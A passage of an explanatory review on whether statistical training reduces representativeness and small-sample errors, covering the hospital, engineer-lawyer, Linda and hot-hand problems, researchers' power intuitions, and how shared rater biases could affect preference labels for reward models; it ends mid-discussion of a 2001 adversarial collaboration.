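# Does statistical training reduce heuristic errors in human judgement and labelling?

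## What are representativeness errors and small-sample errors?

The representativeness heuristic is a shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) illustrates it with Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail. People rank Steve's possible occupations by how well he fits their picture of each, so they rank librarian high, although there are far more farmers than librarians.

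The shortcut often works, because typical cases are often common ones. It goes wrong when something changes the probability of an outcome but not the resemblance, and four errors follow from this:

- Sample-size neglect is giving an estimate the same trust whatever the number of observations behind it.
- Base-rate neglect is ignoring how common a category is when judging whether a case belongs to it.
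- The conjunction fallacy is judging "A and B" more probable than A alone.
- Neglect of regression to the mean is expecting an extreme result to repeat itself, when chance played a part in it and a less extreme result will probably follow.

### Sample size and the hospital problem

According to the law of large numbers, larger random samples tend to resemble their population more closely. Many people expect small samples to resemble it just as closely, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman called the belief in the law of small numbers. The same belief leads to the gambler's fallacy, in which a roulette player feels that black is due after a long run of red because they expect even a few spins to balance out.

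Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, tested the effect of sample size with a question about two hospitals. The larger hospital has about 45 births a day and the smaller about 15. Roughly half of all babies are boys, but the percentage varies from day to day. For a year each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. Which hospital records more such days?

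The smaller hospital has more such days, about 55 a year compared with 25. With 15 births, more than 60% boys means at least 10 boys. Fifteen births can come in 32,768 equally likely orders of boys and girls, and 4,944 of those contain at least 10 boys, so the chance on any one day is about 0.15. In the larger hospital the threshold is 28 boys out of 45, and the same calculation gives a chance of about 0.07. The chances differ because percentages from small samples vary more. The standard deviation of the daily percentage, a measure of that variation, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) for n births. That is about 13 percentage points with 15 births and 7.5 with 45, so days more than ten points above half are more common in the smaller hospital.

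Kahneman and Tversky asked Stanford undergraduates with no background in probability or statistics, and offered a dollar for a correct answer to one randomly chosen problem. Of the 50 who saw this wording, 28 answered that the two hospitals would record about the same number of days, 12 chose the larger hospital, and only 10 chose the smaller, which is the correct answer and which more would have chosen by guessing at random. The counts in the 1974 article, 53 for "about the same" and 21 for each hospital, seem to include a second group who were asked about days with less than 60% boys, for whom the larger hospital was the correct answer. The heuristic explains the most common answer, because 60% boys is equally similar to an even split in either hospital, so the two events feel equally likely.

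A separate set of studies in the same paper, mostly with Israeli high-school students, supports the same conclusion. Different groups estimated how the daily share of boys would vary in a region with 10, 100 or 1,000 births a day, and all of them produced practically the same curve. The spread of that curve was about right for a region with five births a day.

People do have some feeling for sample size. In *Intuitions About Sample Size*, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997) collected 35 studies that used three-option questions of this type. In 29 of them, people had to judge how the results of many samples vary, as in the hospital problem with its year of daily percentages, and the median share of correct answers was 33%. The other six asked about a single sample, for example which hospital was more likely to have over 60% boys on one particular day, and the median was 76%. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's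 explanation is that people expect a larger sample to give a better estimate, but that this intuition does not tell them how the averages of many samples will spread out. Six studies are not many, but the two sets of scores hardly overlap. Changing a few words in the question can make the same people score much better or worse, so a comparison between trained and untrained people means little unless both groups answered the same version.

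### Base rates and the engineer and lawyer problem

In another experiment, described in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave 171 volunteers five short personality sketches and said they came at random from a file on 100 professionals. They told 85 volunteers that the file held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other 86 that it held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One sketch described Jack, a careful man of 45 who takes no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The volunteers wrote down the probability that Jack was an engineer.

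Bayes' rule, the formula for combining new evidence with what one knew beforehand, shows how far the make-up of the file should matter. In terms of odds it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the person is an engineer before anyone reads the sketch, here 30 to 70 or 70 to 30. The likelihood ratio is the probability of such a sketch if the person is an engineer, divided by its probability if he is a lawyer. The posterior odds are the odds after reading it.

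Suppose a sketch fits 20% of engineers and 10% of lawyers, so it is twice as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer. In the file with 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, it fits 6 engineers and 7 lawyers, so the chance that the person is an engineer is 6 in 13, or about 46%. In the file with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, it fits 14 engineers and 3 lawyers, so the chance is 14 in 17, or about 82%. The formula gives the same results, with odds of 30/70 × 2 = 0.86 for the first file and 70/30 × 2 = 4.67 for the second.

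The odds for the two files differ by a factor of 5.44 whatever the likelihood ratio, because the ratio cancels. Researchers can therefore check whether the volunteers took account of the file without knowing how strongly a love of mathematical puzzles suggests that someone is an engineer.

The volunteers took very little account of the base rate. The average answer was 50% in the group whose file had 30 engineers and 55% in the group whose file had 70. If 50% is right for a sketch from the first file, the right answer for the same sketch from the second is about 84%. Another sketch, of a man called Dick, contained nothing that bore on his profession. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, when it should have been 30% and 70%. Yet when the volunteers had no sketch, they gave exactly 30% and 70%. They could therefore use the base rate, but mostly stopped using it once they had a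 description, even an uninformative one.

Kahneman and Tversky expected people to give base rates more weight when the rates are extreme or when the possible outcomes bring no clear stereotype to mind, so they did not claim that people always ignore base rates.

### Conjunctions and regression to the mean

The conjunction fallacy breaks a simpler rule, stated in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). The probability of A and B together cannot exceed the probability of A, because every case of "A and B" is also a case of A. An added detail can make a description more typical while making it less probable. This is why many people think that Linda, a character in a well-known test problem, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

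Regression to the mean is harder to see. Suppose a person scores 140 on an IQ test with an average of 100. The score reflects ability plus some luck, and people with very high scores are more likely to have had good luck than bad. The best estimate of their true score is therefore below 140. The gap depends on the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.9, the estimate is 100 + 0.9 × 40, or 136. With a reliability of 0.5, it is 120.

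Kahneman and Tversky gave graduate students in psychology a problem of this kind and asked for a range that would contain the true score with 95% confidence. Of 108 students, 73 centred their range on 140, as if luck had played no part. Only 24 correctly moved it towards the average, and 11 moved it further away.

The same graduate students read about flight school instructors who noticed that pilots usually flew worse after being praised for an excellent manoeuvre, and concluded that praise does harm. But an excellent manoeuvre is partly luck, so the next one will tend to be more ordinary whatever the instructor does. None of the students suggested this. They proposed other explanations, such as that praise made the pilots overconfident.

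Researchers disagree about whether a single shortcut causes all of these errors. The review *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment* treats the neglect of base rates, sample size and predictability as separate from judging by resemblance. It also says that people do consider these factors when judging how *confident* to be, even when they give them too little weight in judging the probability itself. People give wrong answers on either account, and the question of whether training helps is about those answers rather than their cause.

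### Knowing a rule, noticing that it applies, using it unprompted

"Training helps" can mean three different things.

A person may learn a statistical rule, for instance that averages from small samples vary more than averages from large ones, and an examiner can test this by asking for the rule directly. A person may also learn to notice that the rule applies when a problem is about hospitals or pilots and doesn't mention sampling. And a person may use the rule unprompted in ordinary life or work, where a tempting answer is already at hand.

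The flight school example shows that people can know a statistical concept and still not notice when it applies. The graduate students did not recognise regression in a story about praise, although Kahneman and Tversky had no doubt that the students had studied it thoroughly, most likely through the textbook example of fathers' and sons' heights.

People may also notice relevant information and still not use it. Kahneman and Tversky gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of Tom W., an orderly, rather cold student with a taste for science fiction. They told the students that a psychologist had written it from projective tests, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots. The students had little faith in such tests. Their median estimate was that predictions based on them would pick the right field of study 23% of the time. They must also have known that the humanities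 and education have many more students than computer science (a separate group put the ratio at about 3 to 1). Yet more than 95% of them went by the sketch and ranked computer science as the more likely field for Tom W. than the humanities or education.

People sometimes reason statistically without any training. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) gives a thought experiment. A man who is baffled that all nine of his grandchildren are boys sounds sensible, but a man who is baffled that all three of his are boys sounds odd, because three boys could easily be chance. Nisbett and colleagues argued that people reason statistically when the role of chance is easy to see, or when their culture treats statistics as the proper way to think about a problem, as it does with games of chance. They also reported that training makes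 people more likely to take a statistical approach and improves their reasoning when they do. These two measures correspond roughly to noticing that a statistical rule applies and knowing the rule, and a study that reports a single score for correct answers can't separate them.

### Why trained and untrained people are hard to compare

It is hard to tell whether statistical training works by giving the same problems to people with and without it, because these people also differ in other ways. Statistical training is the teaching of probability or statistics, from a session of a few minutes to a doctorate. Domain expertise is knowledge and experience of a subject such as medicine or law, and a person can have a lot of it without having studied statistics. General ability is skill at reasoning and learning of any kind. A professor of psychology has usually had more of all three than a first-year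 student. If the professor does better on the hospital problem, the reason may be the statistics courses or the ability that helped the professor pass them. Interest matters too, since people who like numbers choose courses that involve them.

Confusing expertise with statistical training can also hide a benefit of the training. An experienced engineer may have a clearer picture than a student of what engineers are like, and so feel more strongly that Jack must be one. If the engineer has also studied statistics, the training could offset this effect, leaving the engineer's answers no different from the student's.

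Random assignment is the best remedy. If chance decides who takes a course, the groups will be alike on average in ability, interest and prior knowledge, so a later difference between them is probably due to the course. When random assignment is impossible, researchers can test people before and after a course and compare them with similar people who took a different one, or they can measure ability separately and adjust for it.

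Much of the early evidence comes from studies with no comparison group. In the 1972 paper, Kahneman and Tversky asked 115 University of Michigan students, all of whom had taken at least one statistics course, to judge whether a sample came from the male or the female population. Of these students, 86 found one person of 5 ft 10 in. more convincing evidence for the male population than six people with an average height of 5 ft 8 in., although the six are the stronger evidence. This is good evidence that the error can survive a course in statistics, but it cannot show how many more students would have made the error without one. Kahneman and Tversky also concluded from the flight-school problem that statistical training alone does not change people's basic intuitions about uncertainty. However, they had no untrained group to compare with their graduate students, so they would have missed a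 real but partial improvement.

### Raters, preference labels and reward models

These errors may also matter in the development of AI systems, which relies in part on raters, people who judge a system's outputs. Some are crowdworkers hired from a general pool, and others are expert raters screened for knowledge of a subject. A rater typically reads two answers to the same question and records which is better, producing a preference label. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then train another model to produce answers that score highly. A rater who cannot check every claim in an answer may judge it by how much it resembles a good one, with a confident tone and tidy layout, or may trust an assistant's third answer because the first two were right. Averaging over more raters reduces random error, which differs from rater to rater, but does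 not remove a shared bias, a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. Heuristic errors could well be shared, because most people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments went wrong in the same way.

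## Do trained researchers misjudge small samples?

Research psychologists study statistics for years and use it in their work, but they can still misjudge small samples. For *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) gave a questionnaire to people at a meeting of the Mathematical Psychology Group and at one of the American Psychological Association. They asked how likely a small study was to repeat an earlier result, and the usual answer was far too high.

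The questions involve p-values and power. The p-value of a result is the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. The power of a study is the probability that it will give a significant result if the effect is real.

### The 1971 questionnaire

In the opening question, an experiment on 20 subjects has confirmed a researcher's theory with z = 2.23. The z-value is the observed effect divided by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average. The researcher now tests another 10 subjects. How likely are these 10 to give a significant result on their own, by a one-tailed test? In such a test, only an effect in the predicted direction counts, and z must be at least 1.645.

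The median answer was .85. A reasonable answer is about .48, and only 9 of the 84 respondents gave a figure between .40 and .60.

To see where .48 comes from, suppose that the true effect is exactly as large as the effect in the first experiment. The standard error depends on the square root of the number of subjects, so halving the number divides the expected z by √2:

expected z = 2.23 / √2 = 1.58

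The expected z-value in the new experiment is 1.58, just below the 1.645 needed for significance, so the experiment is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance of reaching 1.645 is about .47. The first experiment may also have overstated or understated the true effect. If we allow for this and assume all effect sizes seemed equally likely beforehand, the standard deviation rises to √1.5 and the chance becomes .478. Anyone who doubted the theory beforehand should give a lower figure. An answer of .85 would be right with about 29 new subjects instead of 10.

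Another question concerned a doctoral student who had tested 40 animals and analysed many variables. Most of the results were inconclusive, but one surprising and perhaps important comparison gave t = 2.70. (The t-value is like z, but is used when the researcher has to estimate the variability from the sample.) Of 75 respondents, 66 advised the student to repeat the experiment before publishing, and the median suggestion was 20 animals. Repeating it was sensible, since anyone who analyses enough variables will find a large difference somewhere by chance. But 20 animals would give only slightly more than an even chance of a significant result, even if the effect was as large as it first seemed.

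Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to suggest about 20 animals. They next asked people to suppose that the student had run 20 more and obtained t = 1.24, in the same direction as before but not significant. Nobody recommended pooling the results and publishing the conclusion as fact. Twenty-six people recommended reporting a tentative finding, and 21 recommended running more animals. The most popular advice, chosen by 30, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups.

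The difference between the two groups needed no explanation. The effect in the new group was about two-thirds as large as in the original one, and a test of the difference gives t = 0.53, which is far from significant. Pooling all 60 animals gives a t of about 2.9, so the new data slightly strengthened the case for the effect.

Respondents were equally strict about other people's replications. One question described an investigator who had reported t = 2.46 with 15 subjects, and another who repeated the study with the same number. Most respondents said that a t of 1.70 in the same direction would be a failure to replicate, although pooling the two studies gives a t of about 3.0.

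The researchers were also too optimistic about correlations. They were asked to suppose that someone had measured 20 variables on 100 people and found 27 of the 190 correlations significant, with an average size of .31, and to estimate how many of the 27 would be significant again with 40 people. Their median answer was 18, but Tversky and Kahneman considered 8 to 10 a generous estimate. A correlation needs to be about .31 to reach significance in a sample of 40, so only about half would pass even if none of them changed. Many will also shrink through regression to the mean, because they were picked out for being large. With 190 correlations, chance alone would make nine or ten significant.

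Tversky and Kahneman attribute both the optimism and the strictness to the belief in the law of small numbers. People with this belief expect a real effect to show up every time, and when it doesn't, they look for a cause. This could explain why research experience doesn't correct the mistake, since a researcher who always finds a reason for a discrepancy never learns how much samples vary by chance.

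### How far the questionnaire can be trusted

The audiences at the two meetings gave almost the same median answers, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that knowing logic and probability theory does not remove the wrong intuitions. The comparison gives only limited support for that conclusion. The respondents were people at the meetings who agreed to fill in a form, and Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that they were typical of psychologists. The article does not give the size of each audience or how widely the answers varied. Finding no difference between two small groups is also weak evidence that none exists, for the reasons the article itself gives. As with the Michigan students in the 1972 paper, there was no untrained group for comparison.

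Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers?"*, called the article "shockingly sparse on details" and knew of no replication. Its counts are also puzzling, because the votes on what the student should do next add up to 77, two more than the number who answered the previous question. Syed was assessing a plan by Hong and Feldman to repeat the questionnaire with members of the public, using simpler wording and several sample sizes for each problem. The journal platform Peer Community in Registered Reports accepted the plan in June 2023, before Hong and Feldman had collected any data. Their design can test whether people in general hold the belief, but it can't measure the effect of training because it includes no researchers.

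Better-designed experiments with untrained people support the general idea, with some corrections. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, tested 104 customers at a Pittsburgh food court and 308 students at Berkeley. A computer had simulated a million sets of ten coin flips, and participants estimated how often various outcomes had occurred. More accurate answers improved their chance of winning money, although the average mistake cost them only a few cents.

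When asked how often another head had followed nine heads in a row, the shoppers answered 32% on average and the students 35%. These low estimates are an example of the gambler's fallacy, which also affects some judges and loan officers at work. But the students' median answer was exactly 50%, and 44% of them answered correctly for every length of streak. Of the students who made mistakes, two-thirds never gave a figure above 50%, and none erred consistently in the other direction. The average therefore reflects a strong error in some people and none in many others. Nearly everyone got the much harder 1971 question about ten new subjects wrong.

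Benjamin and colleagues also found that the wording of a question can make people seem biased when they are not. The chance of exactly five heads in ten flips is about 25%. Shoppers put it at 39% when asked about that outcome alone, but at 20% when they had to divide 100% among all eleven possible outcomes. After allowing for this effect, Benjamin and colleagues found that beliefs about ten flips were roughly accurate but beliefs about a thousand flips were not. There is a 99.8% chance that a thousand flips will give between 451 and 549 heads, but both groups put it at about 40%. So people may trust large samples too little as well as small ones too much, and a study that tests only small samples will miss the first error.

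### Researchers' guesses about power

If researchers overestimate what small samples can show, we would expect them to plan studies that are too small. Tversky and Kahneman imagined a psychologist who expects a correlation of .35, looks up the sample size at which .35 becomes significant (33), and tests that many people. If the psychologist is right, the correlation in the sample is about as likely to fall below .35 as above it, so the study has a power of about .50. In a 1962 review of one volume of a leading psychology journal, Jacob Cohen found that the studies had an average power of .48 for medium-sized effects.

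But small studies are also cheaper, so low power doesn't prove that researchers have misjudged anything. *Researchers' Intuitions About Power in Psychological Research* (Bakker, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 291 psychologists who had recently published in one of ten journals. On average, they wanted a power of .80, expected a difference between groups of 0.39 standard deviations, and thought about 35 people per group was enough. A study like that has a power of .35, and would need 105 people per group to reach .80.

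In another survey, 214 psychologists estimated the power of particular designs and the number of people needed for a power of .80. The effect size d is the difference between two group means, measured in standard deviations.

| Effect size (d) | People needed for a power of .80 | Average estimate | Power with 80 people | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (small) | 788 | 216 | .14 | .34 |
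| 0.5 (medium) | 128 | 124 | .60 | .58 |
| 0.8 (large) | 52 | 77 | .94 | .77 |

As predicted, 95% of the psychologists underestimated the number of people needed for small effects. Their average estimates were close to correct for medium effects and too high for large ones. A belief in the law of small numbers would not lead them to overestimate. A simpler explanation is that they did not realise how quickly the required sample grows as the effect shrinks. The number needed in each group is roughly 16/d², so an effect a quarter as large needs sixteen times as many people, but the psychologists' estimates rose less than threefold. The underestimates are still a serious practical problem, because the effects that psychologists said they usually study are smaller than medium.

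Knowledge helped only a little. Most respondents (78.5%) could pick out the correct definition of power but still misjudged its size. In the first survey, neither the number of publications nor self-rated statistical knowledge predicted the error. In the second, Bakker and colleagues combined each person's knowledge of the definition, self-rated statistical knowledge and use of power calculations into a single score. People with higher scores judged power slightly better for medium and large effects, but no better for small ones. These comparisons, too, include only trained people. Of those contacted, 26% finished the first survey and 13% the second, and Bakker and colleagues suspected that people who knew about power were more likely to take part.

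Researchers also misjudge sets of studies. van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, asked 1,334 researchers to imagine a theory with a 50% chance of being true, tested in four experiments with a power of .50 each. Suppose that two of the four give significant results. If the theory is true, this is the most likely outcome. If it is false, each experiment has only a 5% chance of a significant result, and two in four would be rare. The likelihood ratio is:

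(.50² × .50²) / (.05² × .95²) = 27.7

If the theory was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, it is now about 97% likely to be true. The researchers' average answer was 47%, as if the two failures had cancelled out the two successes. Only about 2% of them gave a pattern of answers that clearly followed Bayes' rule. Van den Akker and colleagues found no significant link between self-rated statistical knowledge and accuracy.

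Some of this pessimism may be reasonable. Researchers know that their colleagues sometimes try several analyses and report the one that gives a positive result, which makes false positives more common. If the false-positive rate were 30% instead of 5%, the correct answer would be about 59%, much closer to what the researchers said. But half of the researchers read that the experiments had followed plans registered in advance, which should limit this practice. They were no more confident than the others, and about a third of them still suspected it.

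### Misreading p-values

A researcher could avoid the intuitive errors described so far by using a calculator. But other studies suggest that many researchers misunderstand what their calculations mean. In 1986 Michael Oakes gave 70 academic psychologists a significant result and six false statements about what it showed. On average, they accepted 2.5 of the statements. When Oakes added the correct interpretation to the list, only about 11% of respondents accepted it.

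People typically misread a p-value of .05 as a 5% chance that there is no real effect. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 10 are true, with a power of .50 and a significance threshold of .05. They will get about 5 significant results from the true ideas and 4.5 from the 90 false ones, so almost half of their significant results will be wrong.

Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, presented psychologists at German universities with six common misreadings of a significance test and found them widespread, even among those who taught statistics. The question was about a statistical test, so these teachers knew that statistics applied, but they had learned to interpret the test incorrectly and could teach their students the same mistake.

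McShane and Gal (2017), in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, reviewed other researchers' misuse of p-values and then reported new data showing that professional statisticians also tended to treat .05 as the line between evidence of an effect and no evidence. But p-values of .04 and .06 provide nearly the same evidence, as they correspond to z-values of 2.05 and 1.88. The habit of dividing results at .05 may partly explain the advice to the doctoral student in 1971, since one of the student's results was significant and the other was not.

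### The hot hand and three coin flips

Specialists in this error have also made a mistake about small samples. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky looked for the "hot hand" in basketball, the supposed tendency of players to shoot better after a run of hits. They compared players' success rates after hits and after misses, found little difference, and concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo pointed out a bias in this kind of measure in *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies?* (2016).

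The bias appears with only three flips of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, we can calculate the share of heads among the flips that come right after a head.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | H, H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| THT | T | 0 |
| TTH | none | – |
| TTT | none | – |

The eight sequences of three coin flips are equally likely, and six of them have a flip that follows a head. The average share of heads among those flips, taken across the six sequences, is (1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%, while most people would expect 50%.

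The coin is fair. Across all the sequences, four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads. The average of the shares is below one half because its formula neglects sample size, giving each sequence the same weight whether its share comes from two flips or one. HHH contributes two heads to those eight flips but counts no more than THT, which contributes one tail.

By the same method, the average share of heads after a tail is 7/12. A player whose chance of scoring never changed would therefore tend to look worse after hits than after misses. Equal success rates after hits and misses are thus some evidence for a hot hand, the opposite of the original conclusion. The bias fades as sequences get longer, but it is larger when researchers look only at shots that follow several hits in a row, because there are fewer of them. The bias went unnoticed for about thirty years, although Tversky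 had helped name the belief in the law of small numbers.

### Does computation solve the problem?

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that statistics students might learn by drawing repeated samples and seeing how much they vary, but they were far from certain that this would change the students' expectations. They mainly advised researchers to replace intuition with calculation, by working out a study's power before running it and by reporting confidence intervals, which show the range of effects compatible with the data.

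Having to do the calculation helps researchers avoid misjudging small samples. Suppose four of the first five infants in a study choose the same toy out of two. This may look like a real preference, but a quick calculation shows that a split at least this uneven happens by chance 3 times in 8. Journals expect significance tests, which keep many mistakes like this from being published.

Power calculations have had less effect, partly because few researchers report them. In the survey by Bakker and colleagues, 47% of researchers mentioned power analysis when asked how they chose their sample sizes, but only 3–5% of published articles report one, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*. *Effect Sizes, Power, and Biases in Intelligence Research* reports no overall improvement in the power of psychology studies despite repeated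 advice. Part of the reason may be cultural. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* describes researchers who regard any participant beyond the minimum as a waste, a problem that better intuitions would not solve.

Doing power analyses doesn't seem to improve intuition either. Bakker and colleagues calculated the power of each researcher's typical study from the sample size and effect size the researcher gave. It averaged .46 for those who said they used power analysis and .42 for the others, a difference that was not significant. The survey asked about general habits rather than particular studies, so this result doesn't show that power analysis fails when people use it. But if a researcher had used it to plan a typical study, the calculated power should have been close to .80.

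Benjamin and colleagues found a similar result with coin flips. About half of the Berkeley students reported using a calculator, an online tool or calculations on paper. These tools were little use to students who did not know what to calculate, and estimates for ten flips did not differ significantly between students who reported using them and those who did not.

Even a correct power calculation depends on a guess about the effect size, and small studies lead researchers to guess too high, because only unusually large effects reach significance in them. A researcher who expects a medium effect of 0.5 and wants a power of .80 will test 128 people. If the true effect is 0.39, the average that psychologists expected in the first survey by Bakker and colleagues, the study's power is only about .6.

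## Do statistically trained people avoid the conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect?

Judging a study's power by eye is hard, so it is not very surprising that trained researchers get it wrong. The conjunction rule is much easier to apply, because a person only has to see that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet when psychologists first compared people at different levels of statistical training, those with several advanced courses did hardly better than those with none. Training helped only when the two statements being compared appeared next to each other. There is much less evidence on whether training reduces base-rate neglect.

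### The Linda problem

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman gave people a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people to rank eight statements about her present life by probability. Only two mattered for the test: that Linda is a bank teller, and that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

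Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, according to the conjunction rule. Suppose that 10 of every 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and that 9 of those 10 are active feminists. Linda then has a 10% chance of being a bank teller and a 9% chance of being a feminist bank teller. Researchers can mark answers about Linda without knowing anything about real women like her, but to mark answers about the probability that Jack is an engineer, they would need to know how many engineers enjoy mathematical puzzles.

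Most people ranked the feminist bank teller higher. They seem to have judged by resemblance, because other students who ranked the statements by how well they fitted Linda produced almost the same order (the average ranks correlated at .98).

### Three levels of training

Tversky and Kahneman gave the list to three groups with different amounts of statistical training. They also used a second sketch, of Bill, a dull and unimaginative man who was good at mathematics. People made the error here if they thought Bill was more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby than to play jazz for a hobby.

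| Group | Statistical training | Errors on Linda | Errors on Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | None | 89% of 88 | 92% of 94 |
| Medical students and first-year graduate students in psychology and education | One or more courses | 90% of 53 | 86% of 56 |
| Doctoral students in decision science | Several advanced courses in probability, statistics and decision theory | 85% of 32 | 83% of 32 |

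The most highly trained group was small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. On the Linda problem, the 95% confidence interval runs from the doctoral students doing about 10 points worse than the undergraduates to doing 18 points better. This rules out the large benefit one might expect from several advanced courses in the subject.

Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version in which each person's list contained only one of the two statements, so people judged how probable it was without comparing it to the other. The doctoral students gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.1 and the bank teller 4.3, where 1 is the most probable. The untrained undergraduates gave almost the same ranks, 3.3 and 4.4, so years of training had apparently not changed how probable the two statements seemed.

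### When the two statements stand side by side

Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice that the list mentioned bank tellers twice. When they did not, the researchers removed the other six statements and asked 142 untrained undergraduates which of the remaining two was more probable, and 85% still chose the feminist bank teller. Another 119 undergraduates rated each statement from 1 to 9, and 82% gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating.

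Training did make a difference in this rating version. Among 64 graduate students in the social sciences who had all taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the error. Their average rating for the bank teller was 3.8, close to the undergraduates' 3.5, but their average for the feminist bank teller was 3.5, much lower than the undergraduates' 5.6.

A question about heart attacks gave a similar result. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 untrained students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second percentage than for the first, compared with 28% of 62 advanced undergraduates who had taken at least one statistics course.

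In interviews afterwards, both trained and untrained people said they had generally noticed that one statement about Linda included the other. The untrained people did not think this settled the question. When 58 untrained students saw the correct argument next to one based on resemblance, 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing. One student who accepted the conjunction rule explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

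So the trained students did better because they knew that the rule overrides the impression. They could use this knowledge only if they noticed that the rule applied, and most people didn't notice when they were given a list of eight statements.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman did not repeat the side-by-side test with all three of their original groups, so we cannot tell from their results how much training a person needs. The trained students were also older than the untrained ones, and many had won places on graduate programmes at Berkeley or Stanford, so some of the difference may come from general ability.

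Small changes to the question also helped untrained people as much as a statistics course seemed to. In the heart attack problem, the error rate fell from 65% to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. It fell to 25% when the question asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, an idea also used in one method of teaching statistics. With both changes it was 11%, lower than the rate among students who had taken a course and answered the original question.

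### Physicians and forecasters

Medical knowledge did not prevent the conjunction fallacy either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient was a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung after a gallbladder operation. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition, but partial paralysis is very unusual. Most of the internists ranked the two symptoms together as more probable than partial paralysis alone. The average error rate across five such problems was 91%.

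This result shows that domain expertise is not enough, but it is weak evidence about statistical training, because Tversky and Kahneman did not report whether these physicians had any. The symptoms were also part of a longer list, so the fair comparison is with the 85% of decision science students who made the error in the list version, not the 36% of graduate students who made it when the statements were side by side.

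Another 24 physicians, mostly hospital residents, met as a group to discuss their errors on the questionnaire. Most seemed surprised and dismayed to have made such an elementary mistake. A few mentioned "the nature of clinical experience" but did not defend their answers.

The same study included 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and break off relations with the United States, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Adding the invasion could only lower the probability, but it made the story more convincing by supplying a plausible cause.

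No forecaster saw both versions, so none could notice the contradiction. Tversky and Kahneman argued that seeing only one version is closer to ordinary life than the side-by-side test. A doctor or analyst usually considers one diagnosis or scenario at a time, without a simpler one for comparison. If they are right, the 36% error rate overstates how much training helps at work.

### Is the error only in the wording?

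Critics have argued that people who "fail" the Linda problem are reasoning well about a badly worded question. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the shorter statement to mean that she is *not* a feminist, in which case the longer one could be more probable. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer also argued that people do not understand "probability" and "and" as the experimenters do. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues.

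If the critics are right, a statistics course may only teach students what examiners mean by the words, which would explain the graduate students' lower error rate.

Tversky and Kahneman had tested several of these possibilities. When they changed the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, 57% of 75 untrained students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. That is well below the 82% for the original wording, so the wording probably explains some of the errors. The physicians were even less likely to have misread the question. Of the 62 who were asked, 60 said they had taken a listed symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

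Another test avoided both "probable" and "and". Students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The sequences included:

- red, green, red, red, red
- green, red, green, red, red, red

The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green added at the front, so whenever it appears the shorter one appears too. The chance of winning is about 1 in 8 with the shorter sequence and 1 in 12 with the longer one. But the longer one has a larger share of green, so it looks more like what the die should produce. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one. It is hard to think of a misreading of the question that would make this a good bet.

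Hertwig and Kahneman later tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In their experiments, published in 2001, people estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, "bank tellers and feminists", or "bank tellers and are feminists". Asking for a number removed the word "probable". Hertwig expected the clumsy phrase "and are" to make people understand that both descriptions had to be true, and so estimate no more than for bank tellers alone. Kahneman expected estimates with either phrase to be higher than for bank tellers alone.

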